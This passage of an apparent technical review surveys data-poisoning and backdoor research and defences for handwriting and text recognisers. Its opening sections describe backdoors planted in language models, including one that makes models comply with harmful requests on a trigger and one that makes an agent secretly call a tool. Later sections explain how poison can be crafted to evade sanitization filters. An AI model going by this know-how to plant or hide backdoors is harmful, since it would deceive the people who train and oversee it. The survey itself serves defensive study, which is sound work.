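Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. The same held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

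The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned samples, so concentrating the samples in a few updates wastes some of them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the usual later stages of training, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more samples.

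### A partial replication and a challenge

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but not the figure of 250. It planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, it varied the number of poisoned and clean examples, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it usually was with about 1,000 or more. The results showed no steady trend with poisoning rate.

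Clean data in those runs instead kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger. With too little clean data, the agent misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which makes the attack easy to notice.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they trained a small network on correctly labelled MNIST digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7, plus 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They tested whether the patch also made the network read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, although none of the patched images in the fine-tuning data showed these digits.

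| Data added to the fine-tuning set | Share with the patch and a false label | Patched 5, 6, 8 and 9 read as 7 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 9.8% |
| 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 | 4.3% | 60.5% |
| 9,000 clean digits from 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.2% |

In the poisoned samples, the shapes 0 to 4 always appear with the patch, so a model trained only on these samples can link the label 7 with either. Adding clean images of 0 to 4 leaves only the patch as a predictor of that label. For patched digits from 0 to 4, the attack almost always worked with or without the clean data. The finding is therefore about how far a backdoor spreads to new kinds of input, and does not mean that clean data always helps an attacker.

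Language models showed a larger effect. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 number lists, written by a copy of itself under orders to answer in German, never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists, it did so in 72% of its answers to users with the trigger name. Their simplified formula for the strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*<sub>c</sub>))

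Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* represents how hard it is to link the behaviour with the task, and *c* how hard it is to link it with the trigger. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength stays below 0.07 however much clean data there is. A minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary, and in the experiment it was about 500. The formula does not explain why 50,000 poisoned examples worked without any clean data in a different model.

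If a curator trains a recogniser on a suspicious batch alone and sees no harm, that is therefore only weak evidence that the batch is safe. The same batch could still plant a backdoor when mixed with thousands of genuine lines by the same writers.

The number of tampered samples needed also depends on how strong, and therefore how visible, the trigger is. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate the strength a trigger needs when it appears in a share π of one class. The required strength grows as π<sup>−1/2</sup> if the network's features are fixed, and as π<sup>−1/4</sup> if they adapt to the data. Reducing π by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong in a fixed network, but only about 3 times as strong in an adaptive one. On data simulated from the statistics of MNIST's threes and eights, a trigger in 1% of the attacker's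 source class (threes or eights) worked 97% of the time with an adaptive feature and 15% of the time without one.

The proofs cover a single artificial neuron, but the experiments show the same ordering in a small network. The equations also imply that a trigger can be fainter where clean images vary little, such as in a corner that is always black. The paper's text says the opposite, but the equations do not support that.

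### What 250 samples would be in a handwriting corpus

An attacker who altered 250 samples in place would poison 0.4% of MNIST, 1.1% of Muharaf's public training lines, 3.9% of IAM's 6,482 training lines and 5.2% of KHATT's 4,837. In a set of 10,000 IAM lines, the share would be 2.5%. These percentages are not estimates of how many lines an attack on handwriting would require.

The poisoned documents in the 2025 study differ too much from handwriting samples to forecast how many tampered samples a recogniser would need. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the 250 together contained 420,000, while all of IAM's training lines contain about 55,000 words. The documents also taught a crude behaviour, since any gibberish counted as success, whereas changing one surname requires a particular wrong letter in a particular place.

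Repetition might help the attacker. Language models usually process most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, but Al-azzawi and colleagues allowed up to 800 epochs for their line recognisers, in batches of 16. One epoch on IAM would take about 405 such batches, and 250 tampered lines would appear in nearly half of them. If an attack's success depends on how many updates contain poison, a few hundred lines could provide a great many such updates.

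The existing evidence does not show that repeating tampered samples can replace adding new ones. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on their 5,000 poisoned lists for as many updates as the largest mixture received, it still never answered in German. Repeating a tampered line repeats the same writer, words and paper, and the recogniser may memorise that line without applying the false reading to other lines.

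### Bounds on the damage

If one attack fails to poison a classifier in an experiment, another may still succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated number of tampered samples cannot change a given prediction, or cannot raise the loss above a stated bound.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bound the loss. The defender first discards every sample that lies too far from the centre of its class, then trains on the rest. (Outlier filters without such a proof are a separate matter.) Suppose the attacker adds ε poison samples for every clean one. Training chooses the weights with the lowest total loss, so for any other weights *w*,

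clean loss after training ≤ clean loss at *w* + ε × worst loss at *w*

where "worst loss" means the highest loss that any permitted sample could have. If some weights have a clean loss of 0.02 and no permitted sample can have a loss above 4, then 3% poison cannot raise the clean loss above 0.02 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.14. The defender can look for the weights that make this bound as low as possible, and does not need to know the attack.

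The bound stayed low for a linear classifier of MNIST's ones and sevens, but in a collection of film reviews, 3% poison could raise the error from 12% to 23%. This agrees with Suya and colleagues' later findings on data whose classes are far apart. The bound covers only the average loss, so an attacker could still make the classifier misread a few chosen digits. It is also much weaker if the defender has to calculate the class centres from poisoned data.

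Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, protect individual predictions against label flips. Their method predicts the answer that would be most common if one repeatedly flipped each training label at random with probability *q* and retrained. In a simple version of the proof for two classes, an attacker who changes *r* labels makes any particular set of noisy labels at most ((1 − *q*)/*q*)<sup>*r*</sup> times as likely as before, so the probability of the wrong answer can grow by no more than that factor.

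With *q* = 0.4, the factor is 1.5<sup>*r*</sup>. If the wrong answer's probability starts at one in a million, 32 flips can raise it to at most 43%, so the right answer remains more likely. The method works only if the classifier stays accurate when 40% of its training labels are flipped at random, and digit classifiers do this well. Retraining a network thousands of times would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier on fixed features, whose probabilities they can calculate directly.

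### Voting among separately trained classifiers

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects against inserted, deleted and altered samples of any kind. A hash function assigns each training sample to one of *k* partitions. A separate classifier learns from each partition, and the classifiers vote on every test image.

Suppose 1,200 classifiers vote on a digit, with 1,100 votes for 4, 60 for 9 and 40 for other digits. An inserted sample goes into one partition, so it can change at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from 4 to 9, which shrinks the lead of 1,040 by two. After 520 insertions the vote could be tied, but the smaller digit wins ties, so the answer is still 4. A 521st insertion could change it to 9.

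Altering an existing sample counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two partitions, so the same vote withstands only 260 alterations. The proof holds however the attacker designs the poison. It also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this is true only if the trigger would not cause a wrong vote when the training data is clean. A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the poison did not change it.

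Levine and Feizi report that at least half of MNIST's test images keep their answer under more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, the figure is nine insertions. Withstanding more than 500 insertions takes a lead of about 1,000 votes or more, and therefore at least 1,000 or so classifiers, each trained on about 60 images or fewer. With 1,200 partitions, each has 50 images, or about five per digit. This makes rare styles the hardest to learn. The 584 closed fours in the earlier example would average fewer than one for every two classifiers, so most classifiers could not learn the style.

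A variant for label flips trains each classifier on all the images but only its own partition's labels. That would suit an archive that trusts its scans but is less sure of its transcriptions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the original guarantee by using each sample to train several classifiers in a planned pattern. Bagging instead draws random subsets, and its guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

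Even with these changes, the classifiers must still learn from little data. If each needs *s* samples, a corpus of *n* samples supports *n*/*s* classifiers, and even a unanimous vote withstands at most *n*/(2*s*) insertions. At 50 images per classifier, this limit is 1% of the corpus. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible, no defence can beat this kind of vote by more than a constant factor. If that is right, better protection must come mostly from recognisers that need fewer samples.

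### Splitting a corpus of lines

Corpora of handwritten lines are too small to split into many partitions. The table shows how much training data each recogniser would have, and how many inserted samples a unanimous vote would withstand.

| Partitions | MNIST images each | IAM lines each | KHATT lines each | Insertions withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,000 | 1,296 | 967 | 2 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 324 | 242 | 9 |
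| 100 | 600 | 65 | 48 | 49 |
| 1,200 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 599 |

Withstanding 250 insertions would require splitting IAM into more than 500 partitions of at most 13 lines each. Recognisers trained from scratch on 13 lines would be useless, and their votes would have no consistent majority.

Whole lines are also hard to vote on. Suppose 20 recognisers each have a CER of 5%, with errors that fall independently. Each has a probability of 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, of reading a 50-character line perfectly, so only one or two of the 20 would vote for the correct text. The rest would each vote for a different text, and a lead that small guarantees no protection against tampered samples.

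Voting on single words would work better. The same recognisers would read a five-letter word correctly about 77% of the time, so the correct reading would get about 15 of the 20 votes. If no wrong reading got more than two votes, the lead of 13 would withstand six insertions. But a program would first have to find the same word in all 20 outputs, and a poisoned recogniser could disrupt this alignment by adding or dropping words, so the proof would have to cover the alignment as well as the vote. A guarantee against six insertions would also be too weak for the earlier example, in which an attacker misspells a surname in 21 lines. No published method from 2025 or 2026 seems to solve these problems for handwriting.

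Starting from a recogniser that already reads handwriting would reduce the number of lines each partition needs, and vision-language models could reduce it the most. In tests by Ayllon and colleagues, a single example line in the prompt nearly halved the average CER on IAM, so with 1,200 partitions, the five lines in each might be enough for a usable vote. Nobody appears to have tried this. The guarantee would cover only the example lines, and poison in the model's earlier training data could change all 1,200 votes.

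## Finding wrong labels

Certified defences need more handwritten lines than most corpora contain, so a curator who suspects tampering usually has to search for the false labels. Software can narrow the search by comparing each label with the labels of similar images or with a trained recogniser's output. This works fairly well for scattered errors and for lines paired with the wrong text. In one test on West African manuscripts, checking about a tenth of the lines was enough to find 57 of the 86 faulty ones. A single changed digit in a long line is much harder to find this way. If most images in one handwriting style have the same false label, the software may flag the correct labels as errors instead.

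### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Images that look alike should usually have the same label. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a rule for correcting labels. For every training sample:

1. Find the *k* other training images closest to it in pixel values.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours.
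3. If its share of the neighbours is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the sample that label. Otherwise leave the sample's label alone.

For example, with *k* = 10 and η = 0.8, the procedure relabels a 7 mislabelled as 1 back to 7 if at least eight of its ten neighbours are labelled 7. The curator can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

Paudice and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST's ones and sevens, using 100 training digits and a linear classifier. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. The attacker tried flipping each label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, kept the flip that did the most damage, and then repeated the search. Flipping 20 of the 100 labels multiplied the error by six. After relabelling, the error was only slightly higher than with clean data. On clean data, relabelling raised the error slightly, probably because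 it changed some correct labels.

The rule works well here because the most damaging flips tend to be on clear digits, whose neighbours nearly all have the correct label. The defender also had 100 correctly labelled digits that the attacker could not touch, and used them to choose *k*. The threshold η was 0.5, and with only two classes the most common label always reaches that share, so every digit got its neighbours' majority label. On a medical dataset, a larger *k* worked better when there were many flips and a smaller one when there were few. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated flips for future work.

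### Comparing a label with a prediction

Confident learning compares each label with a classifier's prediction instead. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the corpus into four parts. Train a classifier on three of them, record its probabilities for the images in the fourth, and repeat until every image has a prediction.
2. For each class *j*, calculate a threshold *t*<sub>*j*</sub>, which is the average probability of *j* among the images labelled *j*.
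3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. If it differs from the stored label, flag the label as probably wrong.

The first step prevents the classifier from memorising the label it is meant to check. The separate thresholds help when a classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for 4 and 0.85 for 9. The method flags an image labelled 9 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.92 for 4. An ambiguous image with 0.55 for 4 and 0.40 for 9 reaches neither threshold, so the method does not flag it.

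In the 2019 paper, the researchers changed 20% of the labels on CIFAR-10's training photographs. Confident learning flagged 86% to 88% of the wrong labels (its recall), and 67% to 70% of its flags were right (its precision). Removing the flagged photographs before training raised accuracy from about 78% to 91%. With 70% of the labels wrong, removing them raised accuracy only from 27–30% to 32–42%.

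Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to look for natural label errors in ten datasets, including MNIST, where errors are rare. The method flagged 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, and five paid workers checked each one. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, which gave 15 errors, or 0.15% of the test set. In 10 of the 15 cases, most workers chose the digit that confident learning had suggested.

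The other 85 flags were false alarms, so the precision was 15%. The average over all ten datasets was 51%. MNIST may contain more than 15 errors, because the workers looked only at flagged digits.

Wrong test labels can also hide the effects of tampering. In the same study, larger networks tended to reproduce systematic labelling errors in sets of photographs. On the mislabelled test images, they matched the original labels more often than smaller networks did, but matched the corrected labels less often. If an attacker changed training and test labels in the same way, the test would count the recogniser's false readings as correct.

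### When the false labels are in the majority

Both methods learn what a digit looks like from the labels they are checking, so an attacker who controls enough of those labels can distort their results.

For example, someone might relabel some of the fours as nines in a corpus of 1,000 fours and 1,000 nines, where 100 of the fours have a closed top. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each image's neighbours show the same digit in the same style, and that the classifier's probability for each label equals that label's share among images of the same digit and style. The table shows what each method would do with η set to 0.5.

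| Fours relabelled as nines | Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 100 closed fours | corrects all 20 | finds none |
| 60 of the 100 closed fours | relabels the other 40 as nines too | finds none |
| 600 of all 1,000 fours, chosen at random | relabels the other 400 as nines too | finds all 600 |

If 60 out of 100 closed fours are labelled 9, most of a closed four's neighbours will also be labelled 9. Nearest-neighbour relabelling then changes the other 40 to 9 as well, which completes the attack. Raising η, the share of neighbours that must agree before a label is changed, would protect the 40 correct labels but wouldn't fix the 60 wrong ones.

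Confident learning leaves the labels unchanged but flags none of them. The classifier gives every closed four a 40% probability of being a 4, which is below the threshold of about 97%. The threshold is that high because most images labelled 4 are open fours, which the classifier recognises with certainty. Even with only 20 flipped labels, the probability for a closed four is 80%, still below the threshold. Flagging every label that differs from the most probable class would find the flipped labels if there were 20, but not if there were 60.

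Confident learning does much better when the flips are scattered over all the fours. Every four then gets a probability of 40% for 4, and the threshold also falls to 40%, so each relabelled four just reaches it. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every wrong label even when most of a class is mislabelled. Their proof requires, among other things, that each label is more common on its own class than on any other, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which isn't the case when an attacker targets one style.

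Real probabilities are less clear-cut than in this example, and a real closed four has some ordinary fours and nines among its neighbours. An attacker can also choose which labels to flip in order to defeat a vote among neighbours. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an approximation algorithm for choosing these labels, with provable guarantees.

Evidence from outside the corpus avoids the problem. In the earlier MNIST example, flipping the labels of 293 of the 584 closed fours was enough to put the correct labels in the minority. A trusted person who rechecked 600 of the 60,000 training labels at random would still find about three of those flips on average.

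### Why the CTC loss is a poor guide

When a line recogniser is trained with CTC loss, a high loss on a line can be a sign that its transcription is wrong, but the loss also depends on factors other than whether the text is right.

Sorting lines by loss can rank a long, correct transcription as more suspect than a short, wrong one if the loss of a line is roughly the sum of the losses for its characters. Suppose the recogniser gives each correct character a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.02. A correctly transcribed line of 100 characters then has a loss of about 5.1, while a five-character line with one wrong character has a loss of about 4.1. Sorting by CER would put the short line first, because the recogniser's output matches the long transcription exactly and differs from the short one in one character out of five.

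Dividing the loss by the length would fix this example, but uncertainty about the alignment would still affect the loss. In the earlier example with two image columns, the recogniser read the "a" correctly but gave it a total probability of only 0.48. The loss was therefore well above zero although the CER was zero.

In *Boosting offline handwritten text recognition in historical documents with few labeled lines*, Aradillas, Murillo-Fuentes and Olmos (2020) tried to filter lines by their CTC loss, but found it hard to set a threshold because the loss also depended on details such as the number of training epochs.

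Confident learning is also hard to apply to lines of text, because it needs a probability for each class and a line has a vast number of possible transcriptions. Al-azzawi and colleagues also cite evidence that text recognisers are often overconfident, and that their confidence does not reliably indicate when they are wrong. They did not compare their own method with a version of confident learning for lines.

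### Ranking lines by their character error rate

Aradillas and colleagues filtered lines by character error rate (CER). They divided the new corpus into parts, took a recogniser already trained on other handwriting, and fine-tuned it on all parts but one. The recogniser then transcribed the remaining part. They discarded every line whose CER, measured against the stored transcription, was above a threshold of 50% or 70%.

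To test this, they randomly replaced about 30% of the characters in about 10% of the lines in several small historical corpora. On 351 lines of one German corpus, these errors raised the recogniser's CER on test lines from 4.6% to 5.3%, and filtering at 50% brought it back to 4.6%. With only 116 lines and no added errors, the same filter discarded 31 and raised CER from 7.6% to 8.5%, so it must have removed many useful lines.

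The filter also found errors that no one had added on purpose. It removed 38 of 295 lines from Ricordi, an Italian corpus, and a visual check showed that many images were paired with the text of another line. Removing these lines lowered CER from 9.7% to 9.4%. Matching the images with their correct transcriptions lowered it to 8.9%.

Al-azzawi and colleagues' newer method adds a human check, and they call it CER-HV, for CER-based ranking with human verification. It works as follows:

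1. Train a CTC recogniser on the corpus, with early stopping based on the validation lines.
2. Let the recogniser transcribe every line, and calculate the CER between its output and the stored transcription.
3. Sort the lines by CER, and have a person look at all those above 0.25, or 25%.
4. Correct or remove the faulty lines, but keep those that are merely hard to read.
5. Train a new recogniser on the cleaned corpus.

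The recogniser has already trained on many of the lines it scores, so it may have memorised any false transcriptions among them. Stopping training early reduces this risk, because networks tend to learn consistent patterns first and memorise odd cases later. Separating the lines used for training from those being scored, as Aradillas and colleagues do, offers stronger protection but requires several training runs.

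The highest-ranked lines were mostly faulty. Among the top 50 test lines, reviewers confirmed faults in 45 from Muharaf, 40 from PHTI, a Pashto corpus, and 34 from Ajami, a corpus of West African manuscripts in Arabic script. (For two of the training sets the paper reports 75% and 71% of the top 50, which no whole number of lines can give.)

The threshold determines how many lines the reviewers have to check. The next table shows the trade-off on the Ajami test set, which had 86 faulty lines. The numbers of lines to review are calculated from the paper's precision figures.

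| CER threshold | Lines to review | Faulty lines found | Faulty lines missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 138 | 59 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 99 | 57 | 29 |
| 0.30 | 74 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.40 | 58 | 47 | 39 |
| 0.50 | 52 | 45 | 41 |
| 0.80 | 24 | 22 | 64 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.20 nearly doubles the work and finds only four more faulty lines. Al-azzawi and colleagues chose 0.25 after looking at the same corpora, so that threshold may work less well on others.

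Only a minority of the faults were transcription errors. Of the 86 faulty Ajami lines, 44 were in a different script, 20 were badly cut or turned, 20 had the wrong text, and 2 contained no text. In Muharaf's training set, only 42 of 1,431 faulty lines were transcription errors. KHATT had far fewer faults, 44 in 4,837 training lines, but 40 of them were transcription errors. Another five turned up among its 938 validation lines, or 0.5%, though the paper prints 0.05%.

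Most of the missed Ajami lines were isolated numerals, which the reviewers counted as belonging to another script but the recogniser read correctly. The method may therefore find a larger share of accidental transcription errors than the overall 57 out of 86.

### What cleaning did for accuracy

To measure the effect of removing the faulty lines, Al-azzawi and colleagues first tested the original recognisers on cleaned test lines, then trained new ones on cleaned training lines. The table gives the CER on the test lines, averaged over three training runs.

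| Corpus | Original training and test lines | Cleaned test lines only | Both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KHATT | 8.46% | no faulty test lines | 8.41% |
| Muharaf | 10.11% | 8.47% | 8.26% |
| PHTI | 8.22% | 7.42% | 7.33% |
| NUST-UHWR (Urdu) | 6.70% | 6.42% | 6.45% |
| Ajami | 10.59% | 9.42% | 8.78% |

Most of the improvement came from cleaning the test lines, which does not improve the recogniser. Retraining lowered CER by another 0.64 points on Ajami, 0.21 on Muharaf and less than 0.1 on PHTI, and did not help on the Urdu corpus. The paper's significance tests compare the original results with those after both steps, so they do not test the benefit of retraining alone.

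These results are still better than those on the Bullinger letters, where most of the automatic filters raised CER. One likely reason is that CER-HV's reviewers kept lines that were difficult but correctly labelled, whereas the Bullinger filters discarded about a fifth or more of the corpus.

### One changed digit

An attacker can do harm without producing a high CER. Take a line of 50 characters that the recogniser reads perfectly, and suppose someone has tampered with its transcription in one of these ways:

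| Tampering | CER against the stored transcription | Above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| One digit changed | 1/50 = 2% | no |
| Every letter of a seven-letter surname changed | 7/50 = 14% | no |
| An eight-letter word and its space removed | 9/41 = 22% | no |
| The text of another line used | around 80% | yes |

The last figure is typical of the mismatched lines in Ricordi. An attacker would have to change at least 13 characters in a 50-character line to exceed the threshold. Ordinary misreadings add to the count, but a recogniser with a CER of 8% makes about four mistakes in such a line, so the line with the changed digit would have an error rate of about 10%.

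Lowering the threshold does not solve this. If errors were independent, a recogniser with a CER of 8.5% would make at least one mistake in 99% of lines of this length. With a CER of 2.26%, the lowest mentioned earlier for IAM, the figure would still be 68%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would be lower, but a reviewer would still have to check a large part of the corpus to find the changed digit.

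A curator worried about amounts of money could instead list every line where the recogniser's output and the transcription differ in a digit, whatever the CER. The same could be done for names. The recogniser should be trained on a different corpus, because one trained on the tampered lines might have learned to reproduce the false reading. Al-azzawi and colleagues suggest, as future work, comparing two different types of recogniser. Nobody appears to have measured how well any of these methods detects deliberate changes to handwriting transcriptions.

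### Checking whether an image and a text match

*SELECT* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks directly for small errors in the labels of scene text, meaning words in photographs of signs, shopfronts and the like. Its network estimates the probability that an image and a text match. Each character of the text is a separate input that the network can compare with different parts of the image, so a missing or extra character doesn't disrupt the comparison of the rest.

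The network learned from synthetic word images whose true text was known. For each image, a program created false texts by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping characters. It more often used replacements that look like the original character, such as l for i, because annotators are more likely to confuse them. The network learned to tell the true texts from the false ones and, as an extra task, to read the word.

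Liu and colleagues then tested SELECT on 892,000 images from another synthetic collection, after corrupting half of the labels. They compared it with two other methods, which were checking each label against the output of the recogniser PARSeq and using a version of confident learning for sequences. SELECT's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 98.45%, while PARSeq's was 93.94% and confident learning's was 95.82%.

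A corpus in which half the labels are wrong is unusual, and precision depends heavily on that share. If a share *w* of the labels is wrong, a method has a recall of *r*, and it flags a share *f* of the correct labels, then

precision = *rw* / (*rw* + *f*(1 − *w*))

The published figures imply that SELECT flags about 1.7% of correct labels. The last column of the table shows the precision estimated from this rate when only 1% of the labels are wrong.

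| Method | Recall | Correct labels flagged | Precision, half the labels wrong | Precision, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARSeq | 99.17% | 12.0% | 89.24% | 8% |
| Confident learning for sequences | 97.38% | 5.9% | 94.30% | 14% |
| SELECT | 98.58% | 1.7% | 98.33% | 37% |

If 1% of the labels were wrong, nearly two thirds of SELECT's flags would be false alarms. If 0.1% were wrong, about 94% of the flags would be. That rules out deleting every flagged sample from a small corpus, but a person could still check them.

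To test SELECT on real data, Liu and colleagues trained three recognisers on 273,000 images of scene text, then trained them again without the 24,000 images that SELECT rated most likely to be mislabelled. Word accuracy on 7,672 test images rose from 90.74% to 90.95%, from 88.89% to 89.89%, and from 91.51% to 91.95%, or by about 16, 77 and 34 words. Removing 24,000 images at random lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points each time, so the choice of images mattered. We can't tell from these gains how many of the removed labels were wrong.

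### SELECT against an attacker

SELECT has two advantages over CER-HV for detecting deliberate tampering with transcriptions. It was trained on examples with only one or two small changes, so it is suited to detecting a single false character. It was also trained on other data, so repeating a false name many times in the corpus cannot train it to accept that name as correct. An attacker would have to tamper with SELECT's own training data to do that.

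SELECT could make a precise attack much easier to find if it worked as well on handwriting. Suppose someone has changed one word in each of 65 of IAM's training lines, and the curator has cut all the lines into about 55,000 separate word images. At the rates above, SELECT would flag about 64 of the changed words and some 920 correct ones. Only about one flag in fifteen would be right, but a person could find nearly all the changes by checking less than 2% of the words.

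SELECT would probably perform worse on real handwriting. The published version handles at most 25 characters at a time and recognises only lower-case letters and digits, so it could not check capitals, punctuation or a whole line. A handwriting version would also need realistic synthetic handwriting for training. An attacker could mislabel a 7 that already looks like a 1, and SELECT, and perhaps a second transcriber, would then have little evidence that the label is false. Checks of this kind cannot detect a clean-label attack, because the image and the text match.

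## Finding poisoned images and hidden triggers

Poisoned images with correct labels may still look unlike ordinary samples of their class, or the trained recogniser may compute unusual features for them. On MNIST, one method that compares features distinguished marked digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy when a tenth of the data carried the attacker's mark. Poison is much harder to find when it is rare or resembles a genuine style of writing. Researchers have tested these methods on digits, photographs, text and software code, but apparently not on lines of handwriting.

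### Outlier filters

Images crafted to lower a classifier's accuracy tend to be extreme, because an extreme image pulls the weights further. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, used this to remove them. Their filter needs a small set of digits that someone has checked by hand:

1. Sort the trusted digits by class.
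2. For each one, measure the distance in pixel values to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same class.
3. Set a threshold for the class so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
4. Measure the same distance from each new digit to the trusted digits with its label, and discard the new digit if the distance is above the threshold.

Paudice and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that separates ones from sevens, using 800 training digits and 800 trusted digits. Adding 160 crafted images raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter brought it down to 7.0%. With only 40 crafted images, the error was 8.7% without the filter and 6.2% with it, so the filter prevented only half of the increase. Random label flips were harder to detect because the images are genuine digits and lie closer on average than the crafted images to the class they falsely join. The researchers conclude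 that an attacker must accept doing less damage to lower the risk of detection.

The attacker in that experiment did not try to evade the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to pass five common filters, each of which discards the most suspicious 5% of every class.

| Filter | What it measures for each sample | How the attacks pass it |
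|---|---|---|
| Distance | distance from the centre of its class | keep every poison sample within the limit |
| Slab | the same, but only along the line between the two class centres | keep every poison sample within the limit |
| Loss | loss of a classifier trained on the whole corpus | use only samples that the poisoned classifier will fit well |
| Subspace | the part of the sample that the corpus's main patterns cannot reproduce | put many poison samples in the same place |
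| Neighbour | distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | put many poison samples in the same place |

The neighbour filter fails because a hundred copies of one odd image are close to each other. Koh and colleagues proved that, against a linear classifier with two classes, an attacker can place all the poison at two points without making it less effective. To pass the loss filter, the attacker starts from a set of harmful weights, as in Gradient Canceling, and uses only poison that has a low loss at those weights. This is also faster. On the Enron emails, one such attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%, while an attack that followed the gradient through training took almost five hours.

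With 3% poison, the strongest attacks raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. On MNIST's ones and sevens, the one attack tested had no appreciable effect at this rate, which agrees with the certified bound for those two digits. A linear classifier for all ten digits was more vulnerable, misreading 15.2% of test digits when the defender used the distance filter and 13.7% with the loss filter. Linear classifiers misread a fair number of digits even without poison, so the attack caused only part of this error.

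The attacker knew the clean training data and even the test data. The attacks had trouble getting past the loss filter when the defender trained with a different loss function or optimiser. The filters also run without human review, and Koh and colleagues note that poison that passes them may still look odd to a person. In a handwriting corpus, a curator could search for identical images, since no two people write a digit with exactly the same pixels. Adding a little random noise to the copies would defeat that check and still leave them close enough to each other to pass the neighbour filter.

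An attacker who adds much more poison can also shift the class centres from which the filters measure distance. With 30 poison samples per 100 clean ones, an attack on ones and sevens raised the error by 7.5 percentage points when it kept adjusting to the shifted centres, and by 1.1 points when it did not. Measuring from trusted digits, as Paudice and colleagues do, prevents this as long as the attacker can't tamper with those digits.

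### Activation clustering

A digit with a bright pixel in the corner hardly differs from a clean one in its pixel values, but a network with a backdoor reads the marked digit by its mark and the clean one by its strokes. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the network's last hidden layer. The method needs no trusted data:

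1. Train a network on the suspect corpus.
2. Run every training image through it and record the values in the last hidden layer.
3. Group the images by label, and compress each image's values to ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that keeps each sample as close as possible to the average of its cluster.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST with the all-to-all attack by Gu and colleagues, which labels each marked digit as the next one up. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering separated clean from poisoned digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with only 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels.

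K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the last step is to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The simplest compares the clusters' sizes. With 15% poison, the poisoned MNIST classes split 85/15, while the clean ones split between 50/50 and 70/30. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two clusters are separated. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.33 for poisoned MNIST classes and from 0.08 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap slightly.

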